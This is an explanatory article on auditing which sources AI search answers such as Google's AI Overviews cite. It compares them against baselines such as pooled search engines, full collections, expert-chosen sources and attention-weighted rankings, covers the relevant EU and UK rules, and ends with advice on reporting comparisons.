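| Position in late 2026 | Binding on Google since March 2024; the Commission found a breach in July 2026 | Takes effect on 17 December 2026 |

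Neither the EU decision nor the British requirement obliges an AI answer to match the organic ranking. The CMA accepts in its notes that ranking within AI features may be technically distinct from other ranking. An Overview could share no pages with the results below it and still comply, as long as Google had chosen both sets by permissible criteria. But if Google had demoted sites in both places for refusing to advertise, the Overview would not comply even if it matched the top ten perfectly.

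The regulators are therefore concerned with why pages rank where they do, whereas auditors can usually see only the rankings. The British rules should narrow this gap a little by requiring Google to explain its ranking criteria publicly. Google must also give 30 business days' notice of any change that publishers could respond to, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. An auditor who sees sources shift in March could then check whether Google announced a change in February. However, Google need not announce minor everyday changes or reveal the signals it uses to estimate quality. It can also withhold information that would seriously harm its business or help people manipulate the results.

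The complaints procedure distinguishes losing exposure from being treated unfairly. If at least 50 publishers report harmful effects on a market within 30 business days of a significant change, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Feedback only about one publisher's fall relative to another doesn't count. A hospital whose fasting guide drops from second place to ninth has lost readers, but it has no grounds for complaint under this procedure unless the change also damaged the wider market.

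From 17 December, the new rules bar Google from penalising a British search result because its publisher has withheld content from Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found that sites that withhold content from Gemini appear less often in AI Overviews than in search. That correlation comes from simulated American searches, so it isn't evidence of a breach. A before-and-after comparison of British results would be much more informative, with the organic ranking as a control to show whether a site that vanished from Overviews had also become less prominent in general.

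A similar test could examine Google's use of YouTube, but the timing would matter. For up to six months after launching a new search feature, Google may depart from the rule that it must treat its own products like everyone else's, but only as far as testing strictly requires. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association told Press Gazette that the exemption gives Google too much room to make changes with serious consequences for publishers. An audit during those months might record a preference for YouTube that the rules temporarily allow.

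The requirement covers only Google's search services. The CMA has excluded the Gemini assistant from these for now but is keeping that under review. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity are not covered either. The CMA is also considering choice screens, which would offer people alternatives to Google when they search. News Anyway reported that the CMA was still analysing responses to that proposal in early November 2026. If the screens led many people to switch, Google's ranking would be a less reliable guide to what a British user would otherwise have seen.

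## Using other baselines alongside search rankings

An auditor can compare an AI system's sources with baselines other than one company's search ranking. The main alternatives are pooled results from several search engines, all the relevant pages in a collection, a list chosen by experts, and search results weighted by how much attention people give each rank. These baselines suit different questions, and none is neutral.

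### A pool of search engines

To build a pool, an auditor sends one query to several search engines and counts how often each website appears in the combined results. Suppose three engines return ten links each for "is intermittent fasting safe?" A hospital website that appears once in each list has 3 of the 30 links, or 10% of the pool. A supplement shop that appears once, in only one list, has about 3%.

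*Measuring search engine bias* (Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, 2005) defined bias as the distance between an engine's results and a fair distribution of results for the query, and used a collection of search engines to approximate the fair one. By this definition, an engine can be biased even when every page it returns is relevant, for example if its results about refrigerators leave out brands that the other engines show.

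Pooling results from different search systems helps show whether an AI system's selection is unusual compared with other ways of searching the web. It also reduces the problem of one company controlling both the AI system and the baseline, since a change to Google's ranking alters only one of the pooled lists.

The approximation works only if the engines' faults differ enough to cancel out. If they all favour sites with many incoming links, the pool will too. If two of the engines license their results from a third, the pool counts the third engine's choices three times. The auditor also has to decide how much weight to give each engine. Equal weights give a rarely used engine as much influence as Google, while weights based on use would make the pool almost identical to Google's results in a country where Google handles 90% of searches.

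Pooling very different lists can produce a baseline that resembles none of them. Grossman and colleagues found that Google and Bing have few results in common. Suppose they each list ten pages and share two, so that the pool contains 18 pages. An assistant that copied Google's list exactly would have a Jaccard similarity of only 10/18, or 0.56, with the pool.

The choice of engines may matter even more outside English. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the Chinese-language overviews on Baidu and Google shared 103 of 3,183 websites. These figures are for AI sources, but if the two companies' organic results differ as much, adding Baidu to a Chinese pool would change the baseline a lot.

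To study types of site, Grossman and colleagues pooled every page that at least one of their three systems had returned. They caution that their results describe the three systems only relative to one another, because the pool omits any good page that all three missed. They compared each AI system directly with search. An auditor who instead compares an AI system with a pool's average should leave that system out of the pool. If the system differs by 30 points from the average of two search engines, adding it to the pool with equal weight shrinks the gap to 20.

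### All the relevant pages in a collection

Auditors can sometimes see the material that a ranking started from, which lets them separate bias in the material from bias in the ranking. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, did this for Twitter with 25 searches about the 2016 US presidential primaries. For a week in December 2015, they saved the top 20 results for each search every ten minutes. They also collected more than 8.2 million tweets that contained the search terms, regardless of how Twitter ranked them.

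They scored each tweet by its author's likely politics, from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic, and calculated three quantities:

Input bias = average score of all the relevant tweets

Output bias = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵣ) ÷ r

Ranking bias = output bias − input bias

B₁ is the score of the first result, B₂ is the average score of the first two, and so on down to rank r. The first result is part of every average, so it counts most. Input bias is the average lean a person would see if Twitter showed relevant tweets at random.

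| Search | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | +0.55 | +0.71 | +0.16 |
| Jeb Bush | +0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| Lindsey Graham | +0.07 | −0.45 | −0.52 |
| republican debate | +0.27 | +0.53 | +0.26 |
| rep debate | +0.40 | +0.31 | −0.09 |

The top results for Sanders leaned strongly Democratic, but most of that lean was already in the tweets being ranked. For Bush, the tweets leaned slightly Democratic, but the top results leaned clearly Republican. Kulshrestha and colleagues then reordered the tweets by number of retweets and got a similar ranking bias for Bush, −0.46. A preference for popular tweets could explain the reversal without any preference for a party.

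The last two rows show that shortening "republican" to "rep" changed both the set of relevant tweets and the direction of the ranking bias. When an AI system writes its own sub-queries, its wording can likewise change what material is available before it selects anything.

Even this collection was imperfect. A tweet counted as "relevant" only because it contained the search terms, and the scores described authors, not individual tweets. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, reports that the collection included only 74.8% of the tweets that appeared in Twitter's results.

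The average of all relevant pages is also a poor target for a system. If 70% of web pages about fasting were trying to sell something, an assistant that took 70% of its sources from sellers would have no ranking bias by this measure, but few people would want its advice. This baseline can show that a system changes the mix of available sources, but not whether the change is desirable.

For the open web, nobody outside a search company can gather all the relevant pages. Kulshrestha and colleagues therefore measured only output bias for Google, and suggested two substitutes for the missing collection. One is to compare two systems that draw on similar material, so that the unknown input cancels out:

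(input bias + AI's ranking bias) − (input bias + search's ranking bias) = AI's ranking bias − search's ranking bias

This assumption is more plausible for AI Overviews and Google Search, which share an index, than for an assistant that uses another company's index. Sub-queries weaken it even for AI Overviews.

The other substitute is to average a much longer list of results, or lists from many dates, ignoring their order. Google's top hundred results, which Kirsten and colleagues collected for their audit, could be used this way. They would represent the available material better than the top ten, though Google chose them too.

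Researchers testing AI agents in a lab can avoid the problem by fixing the collection in advance. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), human annotators selected and verified a set of documents, some supporting the correct answer and others misleadingly close. Researchers can tell a weak agent from a weak search tool by running several agents with several search tools on the same documents.

*SAGE* (2026) compares search tools on a fixed collection of scientific papers. With the research agent DR Tulu, BM25, an older search method that matches words, outperformed tools built on language models by about 30%. The agents tended to write keyword sub-queries, which suit word matching. An assistant's sources may therefore depend heavily on how well its sub-queries fit its search tool. An auditor who sees only the citations could mistake this effect for a preference among websites.

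These tests run agents on closed collections, so they don't show what ChatGPT or Google cites on the open web. *CITECHOICE* (2026) comes closer to a real product. Its agent searches the web, and a model then writes answers using only saved copies of the pages. The model is instructed to act as part of a product like ChatGPT Search or Perplexity. A separate check identifies which pages contain an answer. Because the pages stay the same, the experiment can vary how a document is presented and measure whether it gains or loses citations. The model may still behave differently from the products it imitates.

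For live assistants, the most useful baseline would be the pages the system retrieved. Comparing them with the cited pages would isolate the last step of selection, in which the assistant chooses which retrieved pages to cite, but auditors rarely have a full list of retrieved pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the displayed citations as that list.

An auditor can compare pages that had a similar chance of selection by controlling for each page's rank in retrieval. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues did this for AI Overviews on health, money and similar topics, and found that the Overviews still cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones. Rank alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but another feature of the documents might, such as their length or how directly they address the question.

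### Sources that experts choose

An auditor could ask several specialists to list the sources an answer should rely on, since neither a pool nor a collection shows whether a page is good. For the fasting question, they might choose a recent review of clinical trials, a guideline on diabetes and a page about eating disorders. The auditor would then count how many of these pages, or equivalent ones, the AI system and the search engine each found.

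A fixed list of pages chosen by specialists penalises a system for citing a good page that the specialists didn't know. It is fairer to mix the pages from both systems, hide which system supplied each one, and have the specialists grade them all. Even then, they may favour institutions they recognise, and their judgements will go out of date as new trials appear. Grading thousands of pages is also expensive.

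The health audit by Agnoli and colleagues is an example of using expert standards, although its physicians' criteria apply to answers rather than sources. The audit used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per question. For example, an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for advising someone who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but 21.6% of those for completeness.

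Physicians didn't always agree on whether an answer met a criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among physicians was 0.681, slightly below the 0.707 between physicians and the language model that graded the answers. An audit with an expert baseline should therefore report how much the experts disagree. If two specialists differ on a third of the pages, a small gap between an AI system and a search engine is weak evidence that one chooses better sources than the other.

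The same criteria could also serve as a baseline for sources. An auditor could check how much of the required content appears on the pages an Overview cites, and how much appears in the top five search results. If the cited pages include a warning that the Overview omits, the system found the right material but failed to use it. If the warning appears only in the top five results, the choice of sources is the more likely problem.

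### Search results weighted by attention

To measure exposure, an auditor can keep the search ranking but weight each result by how likely people are to look at it. The share of government sites, for example, is then the total weight of the government results divided by the total weight of all results.

Agnoli and colleagues kept only the top five results, which gives those five equal weight and the rest none. The output bias formula from the Twitter audit lowers the weight gradually with rank. In a list of five, the first result gets about 46% of the weight, the second 26%, the third 16%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 4%.

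Those percentages come from a formula, not from observing readers. Click data would provide better weights, but people behave differently on phones and computers, and they click less when an AI summary appears. To estimate what the summary displaced, an auditor needs weights from pages without one, because weights from pages with a summary reflect what people look at now.

The AI system's sources need weights as well, because readers see only some of them by default.

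Attention weights can't show which source deserved the attention, because people click on high-ranked links partly because of their rank.

### One answer, several baselines

In this invented example, an AI answer about fasting cites eight sources, two of them government sites, or 25%. The auditor compares that share with four baselines:

| Baseline | Government sites | AI answer minus baseline | What the auditor may conclude about this answer |
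|---|---|---|---|
| Google's top five | 60% | −35 points | It has a smaller share of government sites than the links people are most likely to read |
| Google's full page | 20% | +5 points | It has a slightly larger share than the whole page |
| Pool of search engines | 30% | −5 points | It has a slightly smaller share than search engines in general |
| All relevant pages | 10% | +15 points | It has a larger share than the available material |

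All four conclusions are compatible. Few of the relevant pages are from government sites, and both systems favour those sites, by 50 points in Google's top five and by 15 in the AI answer. An auditor could misleadingly suggest that AI avoids government sites by reporting only the first row, or that it promotes them by reporting only the last.

The auditor also can't conclude that the answer's sources are worse than Google's top five, because none of these baselines measures whether the government pages are better than the others for this question. The comparison doesn't show why the system chose its sources either. For example, it may have searched for "intermittent fasting diabetes" and found mostly medical journals.

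One answer is too little evidence of a real difference. With eight sources, each accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the 5-point gaps amount to less than half a source. If each source independently had a 10% chance of being a government site, two or more of the eight would be government sites about 19% of the time. The gap with the top five is harder to attribute to chance, because if the probability were 60%, two or fewer would be government sites only about 5% of the time. The same gaps across a thousand questions would be strong evidence of real differences, but two of the gaps would still be positive and two negative.

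With attention weights, the comparison also depends on the order of the results, even when the sites are the same. Three of the top five results are government sites. Under the weights from the Twitter audit, they get 87% of the weight if they rank first to third, but 29% if they rank third to fifth. The AI answer's government share is therefore 62 points below the search baseline in the first case and 4 points below it in the second.

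If the answer shows only three of its eight sources by default, those three could include both government sites or neither, making the visible government share 67% or zero. At 67%, the answer would be 7 points above the unweighted top five instead of 35 points below. Readers can interpret a reported gap only if they know which sources the audit counted on each side.

### How to report a comparison

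1. **State the question.** "Does AI use good sources?" is too vague. "Do people who read the Overview see fewer government sites than people who read the top five results?" is about exposure, and it determines which list and weights are suitable.

2. **Fix the baseline before seeing the results.** The auditor should also settle the number of links, the weights and the rule for classifying websites, and preferably publish these choices in advance. Otherwise it is easy to try four baselines and keep the one with the most striking gap.

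3. **Report at least two baselines.** They should differ in a way that matters to the question. Google's top five and top ten are both Google's selection, so a pool or a set of expert grades would be a better second check. The auditor should give the number of sources behind every percentage.

4. **Include repeat runs.** The auditor should send each query to both systems more than once, at about the same time. If the government share of an AI system's sources varies by ten points between runs, a five-point gap for that query is not a finding.

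5. **Say whether the sign holds.** If the AI system is below every baseline, the auditor can make a fairly general claim. If the sign changes, the claim should name the baseline. In the invented example, "fewer government sites than Google's top five" would be accurate, while "fewer government sites than search" would be wrong for the full page.
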